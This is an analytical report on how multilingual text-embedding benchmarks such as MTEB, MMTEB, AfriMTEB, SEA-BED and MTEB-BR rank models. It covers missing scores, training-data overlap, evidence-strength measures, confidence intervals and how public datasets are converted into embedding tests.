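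Suppose 101 models are ranked on 131 datasets. One model comes 20th on 100 of them but would come 90th on the other 31, which are in languages it doesn't support. A second model comes 30th on every dataset. If both have complete results, the second model wins by 9,301 points to 8,441. If the first model's developer leaves out the 31 datasets, the method gives that model 50 points for each, and it wins by 9,650 to about 9,292.

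Results from the Southeast Asian benchmark suggest that such cases are realistic. GritLM-7B narrowly beat multilingual-e5-large-instruct in Indonesian but trailed it by 54 points in Lao, a language it doesn't support. Averaged over the two languages, it was about 26 points behind. If its developers had tested only the languages it supports, averaging the existing scores would have put it about one point behind (80.5 to 81.7).

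Missing scores can make a model look better or worse than it is, depending on why they are missing. A model benefits from skipping languages it doesn't support. Older models that lack results on new datasets may also benefit, if newer models would have beaten them there. A strong commercial model that is too expensive to test fully loses points, because it gets an average result on datasets where it would probably have done well. Giving untested models last place would remove the reward for skipping hard languages, but it would penalise the commercial model even more.

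Calculating the ranking with the best and worst possible results for C shows how much its missing scores matter. With the invented scores above, Himmi and colleagues' method gives B 5.33 points, A 4.67 and C 2. If C came last in both Burmese and Lao, A and B would tie with 6 points each and C would have none. If C came first in both, all three would tie with 4. The available results aren't enough to determine which model is best, even though the method produces a clear winner.

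### Removing models that trained on the benchmark

Analysts also deliberately exclude models that were trained on the benchmark's own datasets. In the Slavic study, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues kept only open models that had not been trained on any of the benchmark data for the task category being compared. This left 52 models for retrieval and between 88 and 109 for each of the other categories. Retrieval probably has fewer because developers train on retrieval datasets more often, but missing results may also explain part of the difference.

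The retrieval winners were unusual. LaBSE-ru-turbo came first in six of the ten Slavic languages with retrieval data, bilingual-embedding-large in three, and jina-embeddings-v3 in one. Llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which led clustering in all 12 languages, was absent from the top retrieval results. The filter may have removed stronger models, so ranking first among these 52 doesn't show that a model is the best available for Slavic search.

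It is less certain that the filter removed llama-embed-nemotron-8b. Gjorgjevikj and colleagues give the filter as the reason in one passage and as a potential reason in another. Elsewhere they credit the model with competitive results in "several retrieval settings", which it couldn't have if it had been excluded. The model was trained on only one or two of the suite's datasets, but a single retrieval dataset would have been enough to exclude it from the whole retrieval category.

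The same filter can keep a model that has trained on far more benchmark data. KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B-2511 has a zero-shot score of 73%, but it came first in multilabel classification in six of the seven Slavic languages with data. It passed because the filter checks only the training data for one category at a time.

The number of models ranked in a category also affects the top-ten credit. Tenth place earns 0.1 in every category, but it puts a model in the top 19% for retrieval and the top 11% for classification. Gjorgjevikj and colleagues acknowledge that differences in their overall scores may partly reflect these different sets of models.

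### What the zero-shot score can't show

Chung and colleagues call MTEB's zero-shot score (the share of datasets that a model did not train on) a coarse estimate. They distinguish the problem it addresses from ordinary leakage, in which a model's training data includes the test examples. A model trained only on a dataset's training portion has not been given the test answers, but it has learned from very similar texts and labels. The formula counts a dataset once in either case, however much of it the model used.

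The score also relies on developers to disclose their training data, and it can miss related datasets. For example, training on the FLORES translations exposes a model to much of the text used in SIB-200 and Belebele, even if its developer lists only FLORES.

A high zero-shot score for the whole suite can hide a problem in one category or language. A model that trained on all three instruction retrieval datasets would still have a zero-shot score of 98%, although those datasets determine a ninth of its mean across categories. SIB-200 is the suite's only clustering dataset for German, Spanish and Hindi, so a model that trained on it would have no zero-shot clustering result in any of those languages, but its overall zero-shot score would fall by less than two points.

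The zero-shot score also doesn't measure how much a model gained from its training data. Chung and colleagues plotted average performance against zero-shot scores on the original English benchmark and found that the highest-ranking models had trained on benchmark datasets. They conclude that this training caused the high performance, and that lower-ranked models might do better on unfamiliar data. The plot alone can't prove this, because developers who collect more training data may also build better models in other ways.

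An analyst could compare two models only on datasets that neither trained on, instead of excluding whole models. The two leading models, Harrier-OSS-v1-27B and KaLM, trained on at most about 64 of the 131 datasets between them, so at least about 67 would remain. However, the remaining datasets could have a different balance of languages and task categories from the full suite.

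## How much evidence supports a ranking in a single language?

A leaderboard can rank models for any language-category pair that has at least one dataset, but some rankings rest on 16 datasets and others on one. Two 2026 studies by Gjorgjevikj and colleagues try to measure this difference in evidence. Both use the December 2025 leaderboard snapshot and leave out models trained on the category's benchmark data. The May study examined English, French, German, Hindi and Spanish in all nine task categories. The August study applied a further developed version of the method to 12 Slavic languages in eight categories.

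### Grouping redundant datasets

A second dataset adds little if the same models do well on both it and the first. Both studies measure this with the Pearson correlation between models' scores on two datasets, which is 1 when the scores fall exactly on a rising straight line. The researchers group datasets whose scores correlate above 0.9. Then they draw one dataset at random from each group and rank the models on that smaller collection, doing this three times in total. If the ranking changes between draws, it depends on which datasets the benchmark includes.

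In French clustering, for example, the three datasets of news articles, homework questions and academic papers form one group, and SIB-200, which contains translated sentences, forms another. Each draw therefore consists of SIB-200 and one of the other three. This removes the redundancy, but under equal weighting it also raises SIB-200's weight from a quarter to a half.

The table shows how many datasets each pair has in the May study and how many groups they form, so "10 in 2" means ten datasets in two groups.

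| Task category | English | French | German | Hindi | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitext mining | 10 in 2 | 6 in 2 | 5 in 2 | 6 in 2 | 4 in 2 |
| Retrieval | 16 in 13 | 3 in 3 | 4 in 3 | 4 in 3 | 3 in 2 |
| Clustering | 9 in 5 | 4 in 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Classification | 10 in 10 | 4 in 4 | 4 in 4 | 4 in 3 | 3 in 3 |
| Pair classification | 6 in 5 | 4 in 4 | 4 in 4 | 1 | 2 in 2 |
| STS | 10 in 5 | 2 in 2 | 3 in 3 | 2 in 2 | 3 in 3 |
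| Reranking | 2 in 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Instruction retrieval | 3 in 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Multilabel classification | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

(The paper gives four groups for English clustering but lists five. It also gives Hindi both four and five retrieval datasets, and only four fits its Hindi total.)

Bitext mining datasets never form more than two groups that rank models differently, although bitext mining looks like the best-covered category in most languages. In French, the Bible verses are in one group, and the other five datasets, including FLORES and Tatoeba, are in the second. By contrast, nearly every classification dataset gives a somewhat different ranking.

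### Fifteen ways to rank the models

The researchers also vary how they combine the scores. Their 15 methods pair five ways of ranking with three ways of weighting the datasets.

The simplest ranking method is a weighted average. TOPSIS measures how close a model's scores are to the best on each dataset and how far they are from the worst. VIKOR balances a model's overall performance against its largest shortfall on any single dataset. PROMETHEE II compares models in pairs, and the studies use two versions. One counts only which model wins on each dataset and, with equal weights, gives the same order as the Borda count. The other also takes the margin into account.

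The first weighting option gives every dataset the same weight. MEREC gives more weight to datasets whose removal would change the models' overall results more. CRITIC gives more weight to datasets on which scores vary widely and correlate weakly with scores on the other datasets.

### Results for five languages

The May study checks whether a ranking holds up under different methods and different draws of datasets. The second check needs at least two groups of datasets, at least one with more than one dataset. With only one group, each draw is a single dataset, and if every group has only one dataset, every draw is the same.

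Bitext mining met this condition in all five languages, retrieval in four and clustering in two. The other six categories each met it in at most one language. In total, the researchers could run both checks on 14 of the 45 language-category pairs. Five of the 14 were in English, three in Hindi and two in each of the other languages.

Gjorgjevikj and colleagues describe these 14 pairs as having "full robustness", but the label mainly means that both checks were possible. French bitext mining has the label, although they found no model there that ranked consistently high and whose rank changed little with both the method and the datasets.

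The condition also excludes tasks whose datasets all give different information. English classification has ten such datasets, so the study couldn't test the effect of changing them. Spanish retrieval has only three datasets, but it qualified because two of them are redundant. Leaving out one dataset at a time would have allowed a similar test in English.

Another 11 pairs have a single dataset. The May study marks their rankings as stable across methods, but with only one dataset, all 15 methods necessarily put the models in the same order.

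### Disagreement with the leaderboard

The May study also compares its rankings with the leaderboard's scores for the same language and category. The table gives the range of Spearman correlations across the 15 methods.

| Task category | English | Other four languages |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.76–0.82 | 0.80–0.98 |
| Clustering | 0.45–0.72 | 0.82–0.97 |
| Retrieval | 0.50–0.60 | 0.72–0.97 |
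| STS | 0.50–0.80 | 0.73–0.97 |
| Pair classification | 0.65–0.77 | 0.70–0.95 |
| Reranking | 0.60–0.88 | 0.93–1.00 |
| Multilabel classification | 0.57 | 0.88–0.93 |
| Instruction retrieval | 0.78–1.00 | – |

In bitext mining, the correlation was generally between 0.85 and 0.98 in all five languages. Agreement was lowest in English clustering, where one method's ranking had a correlation of only 0.45 with the leaderboard's. Gjorgjevikj and colleagues take this variation as a reason to check rankings for robustness.

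English multilabel classification has only one dataset, so the way of combining scores can't affect the ranking. Its correlation with the leaderboard is 0.57 instead of 1, so the study and the leaderboard must also have used different scores. The study probably averaged each dataset's score over all its languages, while the leaderboard used scores for English alone.

Two other results support the same conclusion. On the single multilabel dataset, the top five models are the same, in the same order, in English, French, German and Spanish. In reranking, German and Hindi have the same top seven models in the same order. These matches would be surprising if the scores had come from separate tests in each language. In instruction retrieval, all the datasets are in English, so the two kinds of score would be identical, and most methods agreed with the leaderboard almost perfectly.

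If this explanation is right, the study's "Hindi reranking" result is an average over the 16 languages in that dataset. But the explanation can account for only part of the disagreement in English clustering, because seven of the nine clustering datasets are entirely in English.

### Five levels of evidence

The August study separates rankings that passed a test from those that could not be tested. It sorts language-category pairs into five levels by the number of datasets and groups. The last column of the table shows the number of Slavic pairs at each level.

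| Datasets available | What the study can test | Slavic pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 38 |
| One | Nothing | 35 |
| Several, all in one group | Nothing | 6 |
| Several, each in its own group | Agreement between ranking methods | 10 |
| Several groups, at least one with more than one dataset | Agreement between methods and between draws | 7 |

The researchers could therefore test some form of stability in only 17 of the 96 pairs. All seven pairs at the highest level are in bitext mining. Only Polish classification (four) and Russian pair classification (three) have more than two groups of datasets.

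### The Evidence Strength Score

Gjorgjevikj and colleagues summarise this evidence in an Evidence Strength Score (ESS). For a pair with $n$ datasets in $q$ groups, it is the mean of four parts:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{1}{4}\left(A + \text{Div} + RS + DS\right)$$

- $A = \min(n/5,\,1)$ measures how many datasets there are, and reaches its maximum at five.
- $\text{Div} = q/n$ measures how diverse they are.
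- $RS$ is 1 if the study can test agreement between ranking methods, which takes at least two groups, and 0 otherwise.
- $DS$ is 1 if the study can also test agreement between draws, and 0 otherwise.

The threshold is five datasets because that is the smallest number that can form three groups and still allow three different draws. A pair with no dataset gets a score of 0.

| Pair | $n$ | $q$ | $A$ | Div | $RS$ | $DS$ | ESS |
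|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish classification | 4 | 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.8/4 = 0.70 |
| Serbian bitext mining | 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 3.3/4 = 0.83 |
| Slovak classification | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.9/4 = 0.23 |

A language's overall score is the mean over the eight categories, with gaps counted as zero. Russian scores highest, at 0.49, followed by Polish at 0.42 and Czech at 0.40. The study describes these three as "comparatively strong" by the standards of current benchmarks. Macedonian, which has datasets in four categories, scores 0.14.

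The ESS is useful because it shows readers when little evidence supports a ranking, such as a model's first place in Slovak classification. But the formula sometimes gives weaker evidence a higher value.

A single dataset scores (0.2 + 1)/4, or 0.30, because it counts as perfectly diverse. Three redundant datasets score (0.6 + 0.33)/4, or 0.23, although together they contain at least as much information as any one of them. Deleting one of the two Slovak classification datasets would therefore raise the score from 0.23 to 0.30. Five redundant datasets score 0.30, the same as a single dataset.

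Redundant datasets can also score higher than independent ones. Five datasets in five groups score 0.75, because the study can't test agreement between draws, while Russian bitext mining scores 0.85 with five datasets in only two groups. Polish classification now scores 0.70. Adding a fifth dataset unlike the other four would raise its score to 0.75, but adding a near-copy of one of them would raise it to 0.95.

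To test how much the scores depend on their settings, the researchers tried correlation thresholds of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and dataset thresholds from five to ten. The order of the 96 pairs hardly changed, but this is only partly reassuring, since 73 of the pairs have one dataset or none and changing the correlation threshold can't affect them. The weights matter more. Raising the weight of diversity from 0.25 to 0.60 changed the scores by an average of 0.15. None of these checks addresses the reversals above, which come from rewarding a pair for being testable by this particular method.

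A simpler measure would be the number of groups, $q$. It is 4 for Polish classification, 2 for Serbian and Russian bitext mining, and 1 for Slovak classification, the same as for a single dataset. Adding a near-copy of an existing dataset wouldn't change $q$.

### Scarcity or instability?

To measure how well rankings agree, the August study uses Kendall's coefficient of concordance, $W$. For $K$ rankings of $m$ models, with $R_i$ as the sum of the places that model $i$ gets, it is

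$$W = \frac{12\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(R_i - \frac{K(m+1)}{2}\right)^2}{K^2(m^3-m)}$$

If all the rankings are identical, the sums are as far apart as possible and $W$ is 1. If the rankings are unrelated, the sums are similar and $W$ is low. For example, suppose two methods rank three models in the order A, B, C and a third ranks them A, C, B. The sums are 3, 7 and 8, and $W$ is 0.78.

The Slavic rankings agreed closely wherever the researchers could test them. $W$ averaged 0.986 across the 15 methods and 0.976 across the three draws, which they could compare only in bitext mining. Gjorgjevikj and colleagues conclude that the main problem with multilingual evaluation is too few datasets, not unstable rankings.

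Of the 96 pairs, 79 have too little data for either test, which is strong evidence of scarcity. The evidence for stability is weaker because the tests were easy to pass.

The methods agree mostly because there are so few datasets. Eight of the ten pairs at the second-highest level have only two datasets. If one model beats another on both, all 15 methods will rank it higher, whatever weights they use. If scores on the two datasets are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, about 80% of model pairs will be in the same order on both, so the methods can disagree only about the other 20%.

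The choice of method made a larger difference in English, which has more datasets. In the May study, llama-embed-nemotron-8b and Qwen3-Embedding-4B ranked in the top ten in eight of nine English categories under most methods, but in only five with MEREC weights.

$W$ also covers every model in the ranking, while users mostly care about the first few. The Slavic classification and clustering rankings include 89 models each. If the 15 methods ordered the top ten at random but agreed on the other 79 places, $W$ would still be about 0.999. A value of 0.986 therefore doesn't show that the methods agree on the best model. The 0.9 threshold for redundancy has the same limitation, because two datasets can produce similar rankings overall but differ on which models are best.

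The comparison between draws is even less demanding. In French, German, Hindi and Spanish bitext mining, one dataset forms a group by itself, so it appears in every draw. The only other dataset in each draw comes from a group that the researchers formed because its members give similar results. The Slavic groups probably have the same structure. Such draws are almost guaranteed to agree closely, and comparing them can't show what would happen without the dataset they share.

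### When the datasets decide the winner

Slavic bitext mining gives some idea of what would happen. The table shows the most consistent model in each language. A model's consistency score is its average credit for a top-ten place (1 for first, 0.1 for tenth) across methods and draws.

| Languages | Datasets | Groups | Most consistent model | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian, Croatian, Polish, Czech, Ukrainian | 4 | 2 | LaBSE-en-ru | 0.86 |
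| Belarusian | 4 | 2 | LaBSE-en-ru | 0.88 |
| Russian | 5 | 2 | bge-m3 | 0.83 |
| Slovenian, Bosnian, Bulgarian, Macedonian, Slovak | 3 | 1 | multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 1.00 |

The top-ranked model differs between Czech and Slovak, whose speakers can usually understand each other, and between Serbian and Bosnian. Gjorgjevikj and colleagues attribute the split mainly to the datasets rather than the languages, because the languages where LaBSE-en-ru ranks first largely share the same datasets. The additional dataset in those languages is probably the collection of Bible verses, which also differed from the others in French. If so, that collection makes up half of every draw.

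The perfect scores in the last row rest on little evidence. When all the datasets belong to one group, the researchers draw one of them and rank the models on it, so multilingual-e5-large-instruct came first on a single dataset in each language. LaBSE-en-ru's 0.86 comes from 45 rankings and corresponds to an average place of about 2.4. The evidence therefore has an ESS of 0.83 for LaBSE-en-ru and 0.23 for the e5 model, and the researchers consider the LaBSE-en-ru result much more reliable.

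However, LaBSE-en-ru is an unlikely winner in Polish or Czech. According to Hugging Face's *LaBSE for English and Russian*, it is a version of the multilingual model LaBSE with the vocabulary cut to a tenth of its original size, leaving only English and Russian tokens (words and word fragments). The model would have to build Polish words from fragments chosen for two other languages, and it is hard to see why that would make it better than the full LaBSE or much newer multilingual models.

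One possible explanation is that the August study, like the May one, used overall dataset scores. If someone had tested LaBSE-en-ru only on the English and Russian parts of these datasets, its average would leave out the languages it handles badly, and the study would have counted that average as a result for Polish. This would be the missing-score problem again, but within a single dataset. It might also explain why LaBSE-ru-turbo, another model named for Russian, did so well in Slavic retrieval.

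The identical consistency scores in five languages fit this explanation but don't prove it. If the explanation is correct, two languages with the same datasets would always get the same ranking, and the study couldn't have detected a real difference between them. The ESS can't reveal such an error, because it is based on the number of datasets, regardless of what their scores cover.

A single dataset can also determine which model looks best across all categories. The August study adds up each model's credit and divides it by eight, the number of categories. In Serbian, llama-embed-nemotron-8b leads with 0.31. It gets 0.25 of that from ranking first in clustering and reranking, which have one dataset each. In Croatian, which has no reranking dataset but has one for multilabel classification, multilingual-e5-large-instruct leads with 0.30. The different winners are weak evidence of a difference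 between the two languages, which are mutually intelligible.

### What confidence intervals would add

Both studies treat each reported score as exact, although a model could lead by half a point on a dataset only because of which texts the dataset contains. The August study warns against interpreting the ESS as statistical confidence.

*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) presents a method that covers both kinds of uncertainty. The method first uses statistical tests to compare every pair of models on each dataset. If 3 of 50 models are significantly better than a given model and 40 are significantly worse, its true rank is between 4th and 10th. The method then combines these ranges across datasets, cutting off the extremes if there are enough datasets, to give a range for the model's rank on a new dataset of the same kind.

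The second step needs at least three datasets, and its error rate can't usefully be lower than $2/(N+1)$. If the first step has an error rate of 5%, the highest coverage the method can guarantee is

$$1 - 0.05 - \frac{2}{N+1}$$

| Pair | Datasets | Highest guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Russian pair classification | 3 | 45% |
| Polish classification | 4 | 55% |
| English retrieval | 16 | 83% |

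A 90% guarantee would require 39 datasets, more than any language-category pair had in December 2025. These figures assume that the datasets are independent samples from a common population, so the real coverage is less certain if some datasets are redundant. For Polish classification, the range that includes all four results has only a 55% guarantee of including a model's place on a fifth dataset. That percentage describes the evidence more directly than an ESS of 0.70, which the August study's scale classes as "very strong".

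Another approach is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data and checks how much the ranking changes. It can mislead when models are equally good. In simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini, bootstrap ranges for single datasets contained the true ranks only 66% of the time when models were tied, compared with 98% for their own method. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) deals with ties by drawing fewer datasets in each sample than the leaderboard contains. It then groups models whose ranges overlap into tiers, because small benchmarks often leave no clear winner among similar models.

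Resampling datasets doesn't work for the 35 Slavic pairs that have only one dataset. For those, leaderboard maintainers could still apply the first step of Neuhof and Benjamini's method to the results for individual texts. That would show whether the top two Ukrainian clustering models differ by more than chance on SIB-200, but not whether the same model would lead on Ukrainian news articles.

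## How have researchers filled gaps with existing public datasets?

The easiest way to close a coverage gap is to convert a public dataset labelled for another purpose into an embedding test. For example, a newspaper archive sorted by topic or a central bank's list of frequently asked questions needs no new labelling. MMTEB consists almost entirely of such conversions. Enevoldsen and colleagues describe only five of its more than 500 datasets as new. Other groups have used the same approach to build suites for African, Southeast Asian and Scandinavian languages and for Brazilian Portuguese.

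### Checking the licence and origin

A benchmark has to redistribute its texts so that others can repeat the tests, which rules out many otherwise suitable datasets. In *MTEB-BR*, Stekel (2026) describes this screening for a suite of 22 Brazilian Portuguese datasets published in July 2026. Stekel rejected one dataset because it copied copyrighted news articles without a permissive licence, and another because it had no stated licence and an unclear origin. Stekel also excluded two machine translations of English benchmarks, because the suite includes only texts that originated in Portuguese.

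A permissive licence also protects a benchmark against losing its data. Enevoldsen, Muennighoff and colleagues (2024) report in *The Scandinavian Embedding Benchmarks* that they keep copies of all 24 of their datasets so they can re-upload any that the original host deletes.

MMTEB requires contributors to document each dataset in 19 metadata fields, including its licence, dialect, script and subject area. One field records whether the texts were found, written for the dataset, translated by people or machines, or generated by a language model. Another records who or what produced the labels. With this information, the organisers could later remove machine-translated and unclearly licensed datasets from the multilingual suite.

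### Converting the labels

The table shows the most common conversions.

| What the public dataset contains | Embedding test | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Texts with topic labels | Classification | A classifier predicts the topic from the vector |
| Texts with topic labels | Clustering | The software groups the vectors without the labels, then compares the groups with the topics |
| Questions with answers | Retrieval | The questions become queries, and all the answers become the collection to search |
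| Sentence pairs with inference labels | Pair classification | "Follows from" becomes yes, and "contradicts" becomes no |
| Texts with translations | Bitext mining | The model has to find each sentence's translation among all the sentences in the other language |

Two of these tests use MedPT, a collection of Portuguese medical questions and answers. For retrieval, Stekel sampled 500 questions, used their 500 answers as the set to search, and counted only each question's own answer as relevant, so an answer to a nearly identical question counts as wrong even if it would have helped. For clustering, Stekel took about 600 questions from 12 medical specialties and tested whether a model's vectors group them by specialty.

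Natural language inference datasets such as XNLI label whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). MTEB usually scores pair classification by average precision, which requires binary labels, so researchers converting these datasets must either drop the neutral pairs or merge them with another label.

Some researchers convert datasets by using information that the original researchers never intended as a label. AfriSenti contains African tweets labelled by sentiment, but it also records each tweet's language, so it can be used to test language identification. NollySenti, a sentiment dataset about Nigerian films, contains some of the same text in several languages, so Uemura and colleagues could use it for bitext mining.

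Two groups can also convert the same source differently. For MMTEB's Wikipedia clustering datasets, contributors took the first paragraph of each article and its main topic, removed articles with more than one main topic, and sampled 2,048 of the rest. Stekel started from 15 broad Wikipedia categories, followed their subcategories two levels down, and labelled each article with the first category that led to it. An article on the history of medicine would be excluded from MMTEB's version, but in Stekel's it could be labelled either "history" or "medicine", depending on the search order.

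Labels with several levels raise a similar problem. A Norwegian encyclopaedia sorts its articles into topics and subtopics, and the Scandinavian team had to choose one level by hand. If the level was too fine, clusters contained two or three documents, and if it was too coarse, there were only one or two clusters. MMTEB later avoided the choice by scoring each level separately.

### Making the dataset smaller

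Public datasets are often far larger than a test requires. The Scandinavian team limited most of its datasets to 2,048 texts so that most models could run on an ordinary laptop.

MMTEB tested whether smaller datasets would still rank models in the same order. For clustering, it embedded about 4% of the documents and drew ten overlapping samples from them, so that the same vectors could be reused. On nine datasets and 13 models, this made the tests 16 times faster on average, and the new rankings had an average correlation of 0.96 with the old ones.

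For retrieval, the number of documents per query needed to preserve the ranking of models depended on the dataset. On Natural Questions, which has one relevant document per query, the ranking stayed the same with only two documents per query. On TREC-COVID, which has more than 500 relevant documents per query, the ranking started to change at about 100. The organisers therefore chose 250 documents per query to leave a margin.

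All of these checks used English data, and the retrieval method may work less well in other languages. A keyword search and two embedding models select which documents to keep. If the embedding models work poorly in a language, they may keep documents that have little to do with the query, which would make the reduced test too easy for a better model.

Datasets built from small sources can have too little text to test search well. One of the Portuguese retrieval datasets has only 244 paragraphs, so it tests ranking within a short list more than finding relevant text in a large collection.

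### Testing the test

A converted dataset can appear sound but be useless for comparing models. Stekel found a clustering dataset on which every model scored a perfect 1.000. Each cluster contained articles about a single news event, and the events shared so little vocabulary that grouping the articles was trivial.

MMTEB tested datasets with two small models, multilingual-e5-small and MiniLM-L12, to catch faulty datasets. Reviewers could still accept a dataset with suspicious results, because a low score may mean only that the test is hard. A good dataset would also score poorly if neither model supported its language.

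Stekel went further and measured how sharply each dataset separates models, using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It predicts model $m$'s score on dataset $t$ as

$$\hat{s}_{m,t} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_t(\theta_m - b_t)}}$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_t$ is the dataset's difficulty and $a_t$ is its discrimination, or how steeply scores rise with ability. Take two models whose abilities are half a unit above and half a unit below the difficulty. On the MedPT retrieval dataset, with a discrimination of 2.05, their predicted scores differ by 47 points. On a fact-checking dataset with a discrimination of 0.47, they differ by 12.

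Retrieval datasets had the six highest discrimination values, while most of the lowest came from clustering and classification. Discrimination mostly reflects how widely scores vary (correlation of 0.88), so a simpler measure would have given a similar result.

Stekel removed the weakest candidate datasets, partly because all models did about equally well on them, and this hardly changed the ranking of models (a correlation of 0.99). Stekel acknowledges that this filter makes a benchmark look more decisive than the available data are. The models may in fact be about equally good at what a removed dataset tests. In a language with only two or three datasets, removing one for this reason could also reopen a gap.

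### Contributors and reviewers

MMTEB gave contributors points for maintenance as well as for new datasets. They earned one point for completing an existing dataset's metadata, two for reviewing a submission, and usually between two and ten for fixing software. A new dataset earned the same number of points whether it was ready to use or needed reformatting, extraction from web pages and several rounds of review. This favoured datasets that were easy to convert, although Enevoldsen and colleagues consider the points system successful overall.

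The open project relied heavily on a few people. In its published tally, ten contributors earned nearly half of the points for new datasets, and three of the organisers earned about three quarters of the points for reviewing. Those three did more than 300 reviews, presumably without knowing most of the languages involved. They asked speakers about doubtful datasets when they could, but they might have missed a dataset in poor Khmer if its scores were plausible.

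SEA-BED, the Southeast Asian suite, relied more on speakers. Ponwitayarat and colleagues had native speakers check the grammar, style and labels of 182 candidate datasets, and removed 13 as a result. The datasets that passed still included the Khmer one on which all 17 models scored 100 and the suspiciously easy Tetum one. Speakers can't easily tell whether a test is too easy for a model, though they can tell whether a text is natural and its label correct. Screening with two small models, as MMTEB did, would probably have caught the Khmer dataset.

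### African languages

AfriMTEB covers 59 African languages with 38 datasets in 14 types of test, although the paper's table lists only 37 datasets. Uemura and colleagues took most of the datasets from MTEB's collection and added six others. The next table shows every type of test in which the number of African languages rose.

| Type of test | African languages in MMTEB | In AfriMTEB | Source of the increase |
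|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 1 | 15 | AfriXNLI (added) |
| Intent | 3 | 16 | InjongoIntent (added) |
| Hate speech | 0 | 14 | AfriHate (added) |
| Emotion | 0 | 14 | EmotionAnalysisPlus (added) |
| News topics | 16 | 17 | KinNews (added) |
| General topics | 0 | 56 | SIB-200, in an existing and an added version |
| Language identification | 0 | 18 | Existing MTEB datasets |
| Scenario | 0 | 3 | Existing MTEB datasets |
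| Reranking | 0 | 2 | Existing MTEB datasets |
| Sentiment | 11 | 12 | Existing MTEB datasets |

The largest increase, in general topics, is the least informative because it comes from SIB-200, which was already in MTEB. The added version sorts the same translated sentences into 14 topics. The suite's real gain in coverage comes from the other five added datasets, which supply 56 new combinations of language and test type.

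Half of those 56 also fill a coverage gap. Before AfriXNLI, Swahili was the only African language with pair classification data, and before EmotionAnalysisPlus, no African language had any for multilabel classification. The hate speech, intent and news datasets fall under classification, where most of these languages already had data. They are still valuable because they test different abilities on different texts. InjongoIntent, for instance, tests whether a model can distinguish 40 everyday requests, such as freezing a bank account or playing music.

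Uemura and colleagues wanted a smaller version of the suite with the same nine languages in every type of test, but MasakhaNEWS, the main African news dataset, has no Kinyarwanda. They filled this gap with KinNews, a separate collection of Kinyarwanda articles. The Kinyarwanda score still isn't comparable with the Hausa one, because the articles and their labels come from different projects. The smaller version also lacks Zulu news data, although the full suite includes a Zulu news dataset.

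None of the six additions brought a new language into STS, retrieval, clustering or reranking. STS still covers seven African languages, and reranking covers two. Public data helped most where researchers had recently labelled African texts for other purposes, such as detecting abuse or building voice assistants.

### Southeast Asian languages

Most of SEA-BED consists of existing datasets that MMTEB had not collected. These datasets helped raise the number of narrower test types for Southeast Asia from 10 to 19 and added new kinds of text, such as blogs and subtitles.

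Ponwitayarat and colleagues could not find all the public datasets they needed, so they made 11 themselves, four in Thai with 3,147 items and seven in Burmese with 13,177. Ten are translations of English tests, nine for STS and one for inference, and the last is a Burmese translation of a Thai news dataset. Public data had run out first for STS, as its high labelling cost would suggest.

The new suite changed MMTEB's ranking little at the very top, but Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B dropped from second place to eighth.

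### Brazilian Portuguese

The 22 datasets in MTEB-BR come from 17 existing sources. Stekel reformatted several of them and built one new dataset, a clustering test based on Wikipedia categories. The suite covers seven task categories, and Stekel tested 93 models on it, including 20 commercial ones.

MTEB-BR provides the clearest evidence that native data can change a ranking. Stekel compared the order of 55 models on MTEB-BR with their order on MTEB's multilingual leaderboard as of 29 June 2026. The correlation was 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 0.89. Llama-embed-nemotron-8b was third among the 55 on the multilingual leaderboard but 49th on MTEB-BR. Harrier-OSS-v1-27B, which had led the multilingual leaderboard in April, was not in MTEB-BR's top 15. KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B-2511 came third of all 93 models on MTEB-BR, so training on the multilingual suite's datasets can't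 be the only reason for its high multilingual rank.

The reason the rankings differ is less clear. Llama-embed-nemotron-8b dropped most in retrieval, and Stekel suggests that the multilingual leaderboard relies too heavily on English data and on mMARCO, a machine translation of an English search dataset. Overreliance on English data is plausible, because 11 of the leaderboard's 18 retrieval datasets are only in English. Overreliance on mMARCO is unlikely, because MMTEB's organisers removed machine-translated datasets before choosing the suite.

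e5-mistral-7b-instruct also dropped sharply, from 26th to 48th, which raises doubts about the test itself. Stekel attributes the drop to the model's English-trained base, Mistral 7B, but SFR-Embedding-Mistral and Linq-Embed-Mistral have the same base and rank 10th and 15th of the 93 models. The three also scored within 0.3 points of one another on AfriMTEB. A difference in how the software ran e5-mistral-7b-instruct, such as the wording of its prompts, would explain the drop better. Stekel checked the technical settings of models of this type but used MTEB's default prompts, so the same problem could have affected llama-embed-nemotron-8b.

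Besides language, the two suites also differ in their mix of tasks. Retrieval makes up 27% of MTEB-BR's datasets and 14% of the multilingual suite's. This can't explain all of the disagreement, because the correlation within single categories was also only 0.62 to 0.80. However, rankings from pairs of MTEB-BR datasets have an average correlation of just 0.53, so two suites with different datasets would disagree somewhat even in the same language. Comparing MTEB-BR with the 27 Portuguese datasets already in MTEB's full collection would show more directly what the native suite adds.

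Stekel resampled the 22 datasets to calculate confidence intervals and found that 79% of all pairs of models had a reliable order, but only about 3% of pairs with adjacent ranks did. The top six models, led by Google's gemini-embedding-001, were too close to rank.

### Scandinavian and other national suites

The older Scandinavian benchmark expanded coverage of Danish, Swedish and Norwegian, for which MTEB had only two datasets, both made up of translated user requests for classification. The team kept these two so that results would remain compatible and added 22 from existing sources, including encyclopaedias, newspapers, parliamentary speeches and court documents. The court documents exist in both written forms of Norwegian, Bokmål and Nynorsk, so they are used to test bitext mining between the two.

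Because each language had so few datasets, the benchmark ranks models on all languages' datasets together. This makes the ranking more reliable but can hide gaps in coverage. Danish, for example, has 12 datasets and Nynorsk only three. The benchmark also has no STS or pair classification datasets. Danish still lacked both categories on the multilingual leaderboard in December 2025, along with instruction retrieval.

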